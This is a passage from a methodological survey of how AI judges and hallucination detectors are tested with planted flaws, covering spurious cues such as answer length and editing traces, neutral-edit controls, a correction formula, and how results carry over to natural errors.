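Only 6% of HaluBench consists of ordinary model output. Two kinds of trained detector reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as evidence of real detection ability. But six surface features do better than that on two thirds of the collection. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that a detector trained on HaluEval worked fairly well on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.725, which is unsurprising if the two datasets share many items.

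The two *R*² values also look unreliable. In the paper's diagram, the baseline scores about 0.50 on freely generated responses, but the main table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. A correlation can't be calculated from only one baseline value. For the other four collections, the table lists 88 detector scores but only one baseline value per collection, so the baseline can explain only the differences between the collections' average scores. By a rough calculation, those differences make up about 5% of the total variation, so the 81% can't describe all 22 detectors. Other figures also conflict. The researchers' own detector, DRIFT, scores 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another.

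In a more informative comparison, they retested DRIFT on HaluEval using responses the model had generated itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This fits the idea that DRIFT had relied on traces in the planted answers. But the model's own errors may also have been harder to detect for other reasons, and the result comes from a single detector in a paper with inconsistent figures.

### When a long answer really is more likely to be wrong

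If length were only a by-product of how ChatGPT followed instructions, it would be useless on natural errors. But *The Illusion of Progress* reports that it works there too. The researchers had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three collections, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers right or wrong. They then compared detectors with plain measures of length. These are some of the average AUROCs when the models had seen five example answers:

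| What the detector measures | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers to the same question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| How much the meaning varies across ten answers (semantic entropy) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| How much the model's internal states vary across ten answers (Eigenscore) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

Average length performs almost as well as semantic entropy and better than Eigenscore on Mistral. Eigenscore may largely measure length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

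The researchers suggest that a model adds detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to more. Length may also partly detect refusals, because they counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and "I don't have enough information to say" is much longer than "1912".

Length can also affect the labels. Earlier studies often labelled answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The ROUGE scores of Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the usual threshold for a correct answer, whether or not the answers were true. Repeating the sentences in answers four times raised a detector's AUROC, measured against ROUGE labels, from 0.852 to 0.964 on one collection. The repetition didn't make any answer less true, so the detector's gain came from predicting ROUGE's labelling mistakes.

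With the better labels, the length signal is weaker but still there. Whether it is spurious depends on how it is used. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 60% are long, compared with 30% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 18 | 21 | 46% |
| Short answers | 12 | 49 | 20% |

Length is useful for choosing which answers to check first. The 39 long answers contain 18 errors, while a random 39 would contain about 12, so someone with time to check only 39 should start with the long ones. But rejecting every long answer would throw out more right answers than wrong ones. Any credit an evaluator earns from length is also misleading if a researcher is testing whether it can check facts.

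The link between length and error can also easily disappear in the next model. Developers may train that model to be brief, or to satisfy an evaluator that penalizes long answers. Either change could make its wrong answers shorter without making them rarer. Such training is less likely to affect evidence from an answer's content, such as a contradiction with a source.

On this view, HaluEval exaggerates a real pattern. Its wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, as wrong answers often are in practice, but a detector that relied on length would look nearly perfect on HaluEval and only moderately useful on natural errors. The negations in TruthfulQA would likewise help an evaluator that mostly judges answers to questions about misconceptions, but would mislead it if false answers began to open with "No". To decide whether a cue is spurious, a researcher therefore needs both the test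 set and a sample of the responses that the evaluator will judge.

### Cues that are available and cues that judges use

A baseline measures how much information a cue contains, not the chance that a particular evaluator reacts to it, which is *q* in the earlier formula. The two can differ widely, as the original HaluEval results show. Li and colleagues tested eleven models on question answering, and none was right more than 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time. A rule that called long answers false would have beaten them all, but the models saw the answers one at a time and had no labelled examples from which to learn the rule.

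Training changes this, as the TruthfulQA classifiers showed. Lynx, a Llama model that Ravi and colleagues trained on data that included many answers altered by GPT-4o, may be another case. Training raised the model's accuracy on one set of altered answers from 69.4% to 86.4%. On the natural responses from RAGTruth, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.2%, below the 82.2% it would get by accepting every response. Lynx may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's edits, or just the kinds of question and error in its training data.

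Judges that haven't trained on a test can still have their own preferences. To find out which cues a judge uses, researchers have to change the cue and keep everything else the same. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this with 11 AI judges from 2023 and 2024 that compare responses for safety. They started with 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and 2,303 pairs of responses from various models.

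In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had an added apology. In one example, the prompt is a request for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real. The altered response begins with an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't respond, followed by the same tweets. The apology is much like a neutral edit, because in the researchers' view it makes the response neither safer nor less safe. The judge should therefore have declared a tie, which the test allowed.

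Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology. For these nine, the altered version won 39 to 97 percentage points more of the comparisons than the original did, and GPT-4 Turbo had the largest gap. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

When two responses are nearly identical, even a slight preference decides between them, because there is nothing else to choose by. So Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested ordinary pairs, in which the responses came from different models, and added apologies to one model's responses. That model's win rate changed by at most 15 points, much less than the 97 for near-identical pairs, but a change of 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar safety records.

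Longer wording had little effect. The researchers had Command R lengthen responses without changing their meaning. On near-identical pairs, most judges whose results changed preferred the shorter version, by up to 25 points. On ordinary pairs, no judge's results moved by more than 2.5 points. Only apologies had a large effect on either kind of pair, although the paper's summary mentions "apologetic or verbose phrasing" together. Earlier studies had found that AI judges favor long responses, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer versions in those studies could also have differed in quality.

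Measuring judges' agreement with people didn't reveal these preferences. If 80% of the safe responses in a collection contain an apology, a judge can agree with human raters by looking for apologies. Within a model family, larger models generally agreed with people more, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to irrelevant features.

The researchers then took a majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases were in opposite directions. This reduced the effects of bias but didn't remove the preference for apologies. The researchers chose the judges using results from the same experiments, so the vote might help less on new data.

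## Control conditions that separate finding a flaw from noticing an edit

The most common control is a set of unedited correct responses, which gives the false-alarm rate. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A model replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical one. Three AI judges then looked for the first bad step in both the edited and original solutions.

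| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 points |

The judges' detection rates are within six points of each other, but subtracting false alarms makes the differences much larger and moves GPT-4.1 from second to last. In an easier version, the judges assessed only one given step. DeepSeek caught the most bad steps (94.7%), but it also rejected 29.6% of the good ones, compared with about 11% for each of the others.

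The audit of mathematics judges by Taşaltı and colleagues shows that this control can expose a complete failure. It used 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen models wrote to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered versions of each solution. Each judge assessed the original and the altered versions three times each, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge did not accept.

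| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (false alarms) | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| One number changed mid-way | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Final answer changed | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

All three judges rejected solutions with a number changed in the middle slightly less often than they rejected unaltered ones, so false alarms can account for every apparent detection. The researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used each changed number, so some of these errors may have been minor.

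The extra rejections of shortened solutions could still come from the visible seam. A sixth version that kept all the reasoning and added only the seam would show how many of those rejections the seam causes.

False-alarm rates also depend on how researchers count missing verdicts. R1-distill often finished its analysis without giving one. Under a stricter rule, which required three approvals and counted a missing verdict as a rejection, it accepted 36.4% of the untouched solutions and 67.4% of the shortened ones. These rates don't show that R1-distill prefers incomplete reasoning, because they combine missing verdicts with actual rejections. Researchers need to report the two separately.

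### Neutral edits and the correction formula

To expose an evaluator that reacts to traces of editing, researchers need neutral edits from the same editor, with the same prompt and a similar change in length. If a clumsy edit turns "each dose is 300 mg" into "each helping is 450 mg", a matching neutral edit would produce "each helping is 300 mg".

Suppose an evaluator flags a share *s* of the neutral edits and a share *d* of the planted flaws. As before, *h* is the chance that it finds the flaw itself. Putting *s* in place of *q* in the earlier formula gives

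1 − *d* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*),

and therefore

*h* = (*d* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

In the earlier invented example, evaluator A flagged 65% of planted flaws. If it also flags 50% of neutral edits, its *h* is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. Evaluator B flagged 46% of planted flaws, and if it flags 10% of neutral edits, its *h* is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. The correction recovers the true rates and ranks B above A.

Subtracting *s* from *d*, as researchers often do with false alarms, would give 0.15 for A and 0.36 for B. Both are too low, because an evaluator also finds some flaws in responses that it would have flagged anyway.

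The rate *s* already includes ordinary false alarms, so a researcher doesn't need to subtract them separately. To measure the effect of editing itself, a researcher can apply the same formula to *s* and *f*, the false-alarm rate on untouched responses. If A flags 5% of untouched responses, this effect is (0.50 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.47.

### How the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that neutral edits are as conspicuous as the planted flaws, and that noticing an edit and finding the error are independent. In every row below, evaluator A really finds 30% of the flaws and objects to 50% of the flawed responses because of the editing.

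| Situation | Neutral edits flagged | Planted flaws flagged | Estimate of *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Neutral edits are less conspicuous | 30% | 65% | 0.50 |
| Neutral edits are more conspicuous | 60% | 65% | 0.13 |
| A mostly finds flaws where it also notices the edit | 50% | 55% | 0.10 |
| A mostly finds flaws where it misses the edit | 50% | 75% | 0.50 |

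The last two rows differ in how often the two kinds of detection overlap. If the two were independent, A would do both in 15 of 100 flawed responses. The overlap is 25 in the fourth row and 5 in the fifth. An overlap above 15 seems more likely in practice, because both the edit and the error are easier to see in a short, simple response. In that case the formula underestimates *h*.

A different failure makes an evaluator look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator finds 30% of flaws in ordinary text but 80% in odd-looking sentences, because it checks those more carefully. If half the edits look odd, it will catch 55% of the planted flaws. It finds nothing wrong with the odd-looking neutral edits, so it flags none of them. The formula then gives 0.55, although the evaluator would find only 30% of the flaws in text without odd wording. Neutral edits can't show that the cue helped the evaluator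 find flaws, so the researcher has to remove the cue.

### What makes a good neutral edit

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents FBI, a checklist with 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 1,884 contain planted flaws in 22 categories, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. The other 516 are neutral edits, meant to be as good as the originals. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and planted the flaws, and people checked every flawed version.

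The study's main finding was that evaluators missed more than half of the flaws on average. When scoring one answer at a time, GPT-4-Turbo also did better with a simple prompt than with a detailed grading rubric. Results on the neutral edits suggest a different explanation for much of that advantage. Below, "corrected" rates are the published rates after applying the formula.

| Kind of edit | Simple prompt: score changed | Corrected | Rubric: score changed | Corrected |
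|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 46% | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| Reasoning errors | 75% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| Ignored instructions | 43% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Problems in long-form writing | 43% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Neutral edits | 29% | | 4% | |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score more often for every kind of edit, including harmless ones. After correction, the simple prompt's advantage disappeared for factual and reasoning errors and shrank for the other two error types.

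These corrected figures are rough because the neutral edits don't match the flawed ones. Some of the neutral edits were failed attempts to plant a flaw, and others were paraphrases by a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. A paraphrase can change every sentence, while a planted error may change one word, so an evaluator might react differently to the two even if it never checked a fact.

The neutral edits also showed that Llama-3-70B was too strict to be useful when it had a reference answer. It withheld a perfect score from 95% to 99% of the flawed answers, depending on the task, but also from 87% of the neutral edits. An estimate of *h* should always come with *s*, because an evaluator can be good at finding errors and still raise far too many false alarms.

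It is hard to edit a text without changing its meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven AI judges detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader or more confident, while others were meant to change only its wording or layout. A program limited the change in length, and three people decided whether each edit had altered the claim, without knowing which version had been edited.

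Only 96 of the 190 edits intended to be neutral were kept. Changes to format, register and word order were nearly all harmless, but all 92 edits that added text failed the researchers' standard for agreement between annotators. One problem was that the editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In the first batch of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% had changed in meaning according to most annotators. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve this, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%.

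Neutral edits that contain real errors can badly distort the correction. If two thirds of them did, and evaluator B caught those errors at its usual rate, its estimated *h* would fall from 0.40 to about 0.18. This problem matters most when planted flaws add text, because the matching neutral edits must also add text, and neutral edits of that kind are the hardest to make.

AI judges can help screen edits, but they also reject many good ones. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers kept an edited restaurant review only if two AI judges accepted it. This raised the share of edits that had worked as intended from 83% to 94%, but the judges rejected half of the edits that had worked.

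A neutral edit should also occur in the same kind of place as the flaw. The planted flaws in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) change the certainty, frequency or precision of a statement, while the harmless version changes only a heading. A judge that accepts the new heading has probably understood the task, but it might still react to odd wording inside a sentence. *MemDoctor* (2026), which plants errors in the stored memories of AI agents, matches the error and the control edit more closely. If an error enters while the system merges two records, the control edit reorders the record from that same merge. Both versions then go through the same later processing.

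Once they had usable neutral edits, Chen and colleagues used them to make the judges' results comparable. They asked each judge for a grade and set its cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of neutral edits. At those cut-offs, the judges changed their verdicts on an average of 5.5% of neutral edits and 31.9% of edits that altered the claim. The rate for claim-altering edits ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For ranking evaluators, this method is often better than the correction formula because it doesn't require the two routes to detection to be independent. It still requires neutral edits that resemble the flawed ones.

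### Rewriting both versions

Researchers can try to remove a cue, rather than measure it, by having one model rewrite both the correct and the flawed response. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, used a strict version of this. The researchers first asked a model a question without showing it the possible answers, to get a sample of its natural style. GPT-4.1 then wrote a response in that style for each of two candidate answers. The researchers instructed it to make the two responses identical apart from the answer, and to check this before giving its final version.

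Rewriting can remove seams, differences in tone and layout, and signs of who wrote each version. In the syrup example, a good rewriter would replace the odd word "helping" with "dose" in both responses. The word would then no longer help an evaluator that checks odd-looking sentences. Neutral edits couldn't measure that help.

The rewriter may also fix the flaw. Suppose it corrects 10% of the flawed responses, and an evaluator catches 80% of real flaws and flags 5% of correct responses. The measured detection rate falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%, because the test still labels the corrected responses as flawed. The rewriter may instead hedge the false statement, which creates a new cue. Someone therefore has to check the responses again after rewriting.

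Writing both responses together, as in *Fairness or Fluency?*, makes them easier to match, but a model that sees both answers may work out which is wrong and treat it differently. Rewriting each response in a separate call avoids that comparison but leaves more accidental differences. Both methods may remove habits of style that naturally accompany a model's mistakes, so neither is suitable for measuring performance in ordinary use.

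### Comparing responses of similar length and surprisal

Researchers can control for an easily measured cue, such as length, by comparing only responses that are alike in it. In an invented example, an evaluator flags 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones, whether or not they contain a flaw.

| | Flawed responses | Flagged | Correct responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
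| Short | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

Within each row, the evaluator's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so it can't tell flawed responses from correct ones of similar length. It looks moderately good only in the totals, where the detection rate is 68% and the false-alarm rate is 32%. Comparing results within groups like this is called *stratification*, and it often needs no new data. Ballı discovered that judges' preference for bullet points depended on length by regrouping stored results.

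Matching should remove a cue without creating the opposite one. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was designed to keep the better response from being the longer one, but Chen and colleagues found that this had reversed the cue, so that choosing the shorter response was right for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, a similar test, instead includes each response in a pair at three levels of style. A baseline that uses only surface features is right for 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench and 62.4% in RewardBench.

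Some differences are part of the flaw itself, so stratification can't separate the two. In Chen and colleagues' study, deleting the conditions under which a result holds changed the length of a claim by a median of 13.0%, while strengthening a word such as "some" changed it by 3.2%. A deletion always shortens a text, and there may be no untouched response of the right length to compare it with. The best control for a planted omission is to delete an equally long passage that the response doesn't need.

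Matching on surprisal needs even more care, because a false number may be improbable because it is false. When Taşaltı and colleagues put the same wrong answer throughout a solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of wrong answers within 1% of the right one, but only 26% of those more than double it. If implausible numbers also tend to have high surprisal, matching on surprisal would leave mainly the flaws that are hard to find.

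One solution is to measure surprisal in the words around the false claim, excluding the claim itself. The researcher can then compare planted flaws with neutral edits whose surrounding text is equally surprising. This controls for awkward wording without removing evidence of the error, but cues the researcher did not measure could still reveal the edit.

### Asking the evaluator to identify the flaw

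Location scoring gives no credit for a lucky verdict. Recchia and colleagues scored five models by both verdict and location on three of their FindTheFlaws datasets. Each cell below shows, in order, the percentage of flawed solutions the model flagged, the percentage in which it identified the same error as the experts, and its false-alarm rate. The flaws in the first two datasets are planted and those in the third are natural.

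| Model | GPQA Diamond Plus | Modified TheoremQA | Adversarial MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 / 53 / 62 | 94 / 58 / 47 | 56 / 36 / 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 / 65 / 42 | 95 / 64 / 32 | 79 / 54 / 5 |
| GPT-4o | 75 / 41 / 34 | 82 / 52 / 29 | 48 / 30 / 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 / 31 / 46 | 85 / 48 / 35 | 24 / 5 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 96 / 62 / 45 | 99 / 75 / 23 | 78 / 66 / 0 |

Location scores on the planted flaws are 24 to 42 percentage points below detection rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini flagged the same share of flawed GPQA solutions, but o3-mini identified the error more often and raised fewer false alarms.

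False alarms alone don't seem to explain the gap. Correcting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96% detection rate for its 62% false-alarm rate gives about 89%, still far above its location score of 53%. The model may have worked out the right answer itself and rejected solutions that reached a different one, without finding where they went wrong. It may also have reacted to traces of editing, or found the error but described it differently from the expert. A Claude model judged whether the descriptions matched, which is another possible source of error.

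Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show how strongly the final answer can influence a judge. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions, without planting any errors, and asked AI models to check them both with and without access to the correct answer. Access to the correct answer raised detection by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but did not clearly improve it when the final answer was right and the reasoning contained an error.

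The researchers then gave seven of the models entirely correct solutions with a false answer key. The models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true key. In 82.9% of the new false alarms, they identified a step in the reasoning as wrong. A model that rejects a solution because of its answer may therefore still name a specific step, so a test should count a named step as evidence that the model found an error only if the step matches a known flaw.

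Even experts often disagree about where an error is. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the step to 64.3%.

For Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues compared outside clinicians' descriptions of errors with those of the original annotators. The descriptions matched in 34.4% of cases, about half of o3-mini's score. A low location score on these medical answers may therefore reflect the labels as much as the evaluator. The 92.6% reported earlier for Modified TheoremQA isn't comparable, because it comes from a model that had seen both solutions, not from independent experts.

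Some errors have no precise location. For *MedHal-Loc* (2026), an expert reviewed 18 false medical conclusions that the researchers had not edited to contain a clear error. The expert could cleanly mark the mistaken passage in only one of them. Most of the 18 reversed an entire finding.

When a flaw has a specific location, scores also need correcting for chance, because an evaluator that picks one of ten steps at random will be right 10% of the time. The correction formula works here too, with the chance rate in place of *s*. In the main physics study, when experts and a separate AI labelling process both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. Random choice would give 15.1%, so the corrected agreement is about 43%.

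### When the cue is in the same place as the flaw

Location scoring fails when the trace of the edit is right next to the error, like the word "helping" in the syrup example. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges of answers based on source documents. When the judges flagged an error, 94.0% to 98.5% of the time they cited a passage the researchers had altered. That is useful for debugging a system, but it doesn't show whether the judges noticed a factual conflict or an edited passage.

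Asking models to explain a flaw helps separate finding it from noticing an edit. FindTheFlaws had models judge arguments about Lojban, a constructed language, one sentence at a time. They flagged 59% to 92% of the flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the experts for only 35% to 72%. They often picked the right sentence but named the wrong error, or at least described it differently than the experts did. On surgery, the two rates differed by at most four percentage points.

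*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* asks people to locate an error and then choose its type from five options. This separates some lucky guesses from real detection, but anyone who notices an odd-looking number can still guess "incorrect calculation". For the syrup, asking for the correct dose would be a better test, because an evaluator that replies "300 mg" has almost certainly done the multiplication.

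Another solution is to add decoys, which are neutral edits elsewhere in the flawed response, made by the same editor and with the same amount of change. The researcher then asks the evaluator for the one sentence that contains an error. With one decoy, an evaluator that can detect only editing has to guess between two edited sentences and will be right half the time. With three decoys, it would be right a quarter of the time. Each decoy makes the response a little less natural, so this works better as an additional test than as the whole benchmark.

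### A minimal design

A researcher with about 500 correct responses from one model could combine these controls. An editing model would make a neutral and a flawed version of each response, using prompts that differ only in the instruction to keep the response correct or make it wrong. At least two people would then check every edit without knowing which kind it was meant to be. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 85% of the edits meant to change a claim passed such a check, as did nearly all the neutral edits that added no text. At those rates, roughly 400 of the original responses would have two usable versions.

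| Set of responses | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched correct responses | 400 | Ordinary false-alarm rate (*f*) |
| Neutral edits | 400 | Reaction to editing (*s*) |
| Planted flaws | 400 | Detection (*d*) and location |
| Neutral edits, rewritten by a second model | 200 | Reaction to editing after rewriting |
| Planted flaws, rewritten by the same second model | 200 | Detection after rewriting |
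| Planted flaws with one decoy each | 200 | Whether the evaluator can tell the flaw from another edit |

This takes 1,800 judgments per AI evaluator, each in a separate call. A human reviewer should see only one version of any response. Before collecting judgments, the researcher should read a sample from each set and run a surface-only baseline on the neutral and flawed edits.

The correction makes estimates less precise, especially for evaluators that often react to editing. If *n* is the number of responses in each of the neutral and flawed sets, the standard error of *h* is approximately

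((1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*)) × √[(*d*/(1 − *d*) + *s*/(1 − *s*))/*n*].

With 400 responses in each set, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points for evaluator A and 6 for evaluator B. That is enough to show that A's raw score of 65% is far too high, but not to rank the two reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between their true rates of 30% and 40%, a test would need about 1,400 responses in each set. These calculations treat the sets as independent, but the versions share source responses. The final analysis should therefore resample all versions of the same source response together, much as Yeadon and colleagues did with solutions to the same question.

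If *s* is close to *f*, the evaluator is hardly reacting to the editing, and the correction will do little more than remove ordinary false alarms. If *s* is much higher than *f*, the researcher should estimate *h* again from the rewritten responses. A clear drop in *h* would suggest that odd wording had been prompting the evaluator to check the flawed sentences, unless the rewriter had corrected or disguised the flaws. The decoys offer a second check. If the evaluator picks one of the two edited sentences in all 200 responses, a score between 43% and 57% is consistent with choosing between them at random.

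## Do results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones?

Evaluators usually score higher on planted flaws than on natural ones, sometimes several times higher, so an evaluator that finds 80% of planted flaws might find only 30% of natural ones. Rankings of evaluators carry over better than scores do, mainly when the evaluators differ a lot. Training an evaluator on planted flaws has helped with natural ones in some studies and mostly failed to in others.

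Few studies directly test whether results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers. Its most important stated limitation is that nobody knows how well such errors represent natural ones.

Natural errors can also be hard to fit into a controlled experiment. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studied AI verifiers that review batches of an agent's planned actions, in different sizes, before the agent carries them out. To include natural errors, the researchers took recorded agent runs with labelled mistakes and presented consecutive steps as if the agent had planned them all in advance. But the agent had chosen each step after seeing the result of the previous one, and the batches left those results out. 83% to 100% of batches with three or more steps contained a step that the verifier couldn't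 judge without the missing results. A second attempt, which inserted a weaker agent's mistakes into the planned batches, failed in much the same way.

### Real and planted errors in the same image descriptions

Wang and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons between planted and natural errors. Their real set is Gemini-3-Pro's original descriptions of 1,000 images, and their planted set is the corrected versions of those descriptions with errors added, so both sets share images and most of their sentences. Evaluators saw the image and had to copy out the description with tags around the false words. The table gives the evaluators' F1 scores.

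| Evaluator | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The planted errors had already been through the filtering described earlier, without which the gap would probably have been wider still.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored poorly on both sets. Because the task requires copying more than 200 words exactly, its low scores may reflect trouble with the format as well as with finding errors.

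The planted set has a different mix of error types, but that doesn't explain the gap, which also appears within each type. These are the shares of false words that Gemini-3-Pro-Preview found:

| Type of error | Planted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown in the image | 88% | 40% |
| Colour | 72% | 10% |
| Position of objects | 63% | 9% |
| Number of objects | 55% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a planted error is a small, local change to clean text, while a real error is connected to how the model wrote the description. The figures are consistent with this but don't test it.

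### How much of the gap comes from scoring?

Part of the gap may come from the approximately 37% of Gemini's original descriptions that contained no errors. The usual F1 formula has no natural value for these because there is nothing to find.

Judging by the published scores, the researchers appear to have scored each description separately and then averaged the results. When precision (the share of tagged words that are false), recall (the share of false words that are tagged) and F1 all come from the same totals, F1 always lies between the other two. GPT-5.2's F1 on real errors is 0.05, below both its precision (0.06) and its recall (0.08), which can happen only with averages. Another model, Seed2.0-pro, has an overall recall of 0.12 but a higher recall on seven of the eight error types, as we would expect if error-free descriptions counted as zero.

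In that case, even a perfect evaluator would score only about 0.63 on the real set. Dividing by 0.63 raises Gemini-3-Pro-Preview from 0.10 to 0.16 and GPT-5.4 from 0.07 to 0.11, but the gap is still about fourfold.

Real errors also have less definite boundaries. The injector tags exactly the words it changes, but people correcting a real error may replace one word or a whole phrase. *Mycelium* measured this kind of variation on another set of model responses, in which several people had marked the false passages. One person's markings, scored against the majority view of the others, had an average character-level F1 of 0.65. If 0.65 were also a realistic maximum here, Gemini's adjusted score would rise to about 0.25. That correction is generous and relies on different data, and the score would still be far below 0.64.

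The payment scheme could also have affected the labels. The annotation company received 17 yuan for a description with errors and 12 for one without, which gave annotators a reason to correct doubtful cases. If they did, evaluators would lose marks for leaving acceptable wording alone. But the researchers checked the work in batches and sent back any that were less than 97% accurate, so the payment scheme probably explains little of the gap.

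### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

*Beyond Imitation* also reports a large gap, though one that is harder to interpret. The benchmark has 1,164 items made from 257 papers at five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro first mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage to contradict the original. The researchers judged how serious each contradiction was by counting the steps on the map from the altered point to the nearest main claim.

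In one example, a paper shows that an image-recognition model can defend itself against malicious images without outside help, but the altered sentence says it can't. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the sentence with the rest of the paper. About a third of a sample of these insertions also fitted badly with the sentences around them.

For comparison, the researchers used 211 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained why. The mistakes in these papers were made by people rather than models, but nobody planted them. An AI judge checked whether each review found the problem the author had described, first counting only exact matches and then also accepting similar problems. The researchers tested their own system, MLR, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, and three older systems.

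| Review system | All planted contradictions | Planted in a main claim | Withdrawn papers, similar problem | Withdrawn papers, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 41.0% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |

MLR and LLM-Review did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. The paper reports this for all four systems, but for AI Reviewer and AgentReview it depends on which columns are compared. Those two found a similar problem in withdrawn papers two to three times as often as they found planted contradictions overall.

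For MLR, 73% is the better figure to compare on severity, because an error that makes authors withdraw a paper is more like a contradiction in a main claim than like the average planted error. The 41% includes much smaller changes. In one, GPT-4.1 altered several experimental settings, including raising a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. If the paper doesn't state the threshold elsewhere, a reviewer can't know that 0.5 is wrong.

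The withdrawn papers also come from different fields. The review systems are meant for machine-learning papers, but half of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and only 31 are in computer science. Many are also longer. MLR found a similar problem in 32% of the withdrawn papers with up to ten pages, but in only 14% of those with more than 20.

The closest match to the planted set is therefore the nine computer science papers of up to ten pages. MLR found a similar problem in six of them (67%), close to the 73% for planted contradictions in main claims. But with only nine papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 88%, so field and length could explain most of the gap or hardly any of it.

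Under the stricter standard, MLR succeeded on only two of the nine, but that standard can be unfair when the author's explanation is vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 contained a flaw. MLR's review said that Lemmas 7 and 9 were not convincingly established and singled out the algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge did not accept this as the same problem.

The planted scores contain judging errors as well. In a separate check, the judge recognised 86.8% of the cases in which MLR had correctly caught a contradiction, so MLR's true rate on planted contradictions is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. The two tasks also differ in a more basic way that a perfect judge wouldn't remove. Finding a contradiction may only require comparing two passages, while finding a flaw in a lemma requires checking the proof.

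### When the planted bugs are harder

People in McAleese and colleagues' study found the planted bugs harder than the natural ones, which somebody had already caught. Human reviews were less likely to cover all the serious problems in the code when the bugs were planted.

Contractors could consult an AI critic while planting bugs, and the researchers asked them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The comparison is therefore largely between natural bugs that a person had caught and planted bugs that the critic had sometimes missed.

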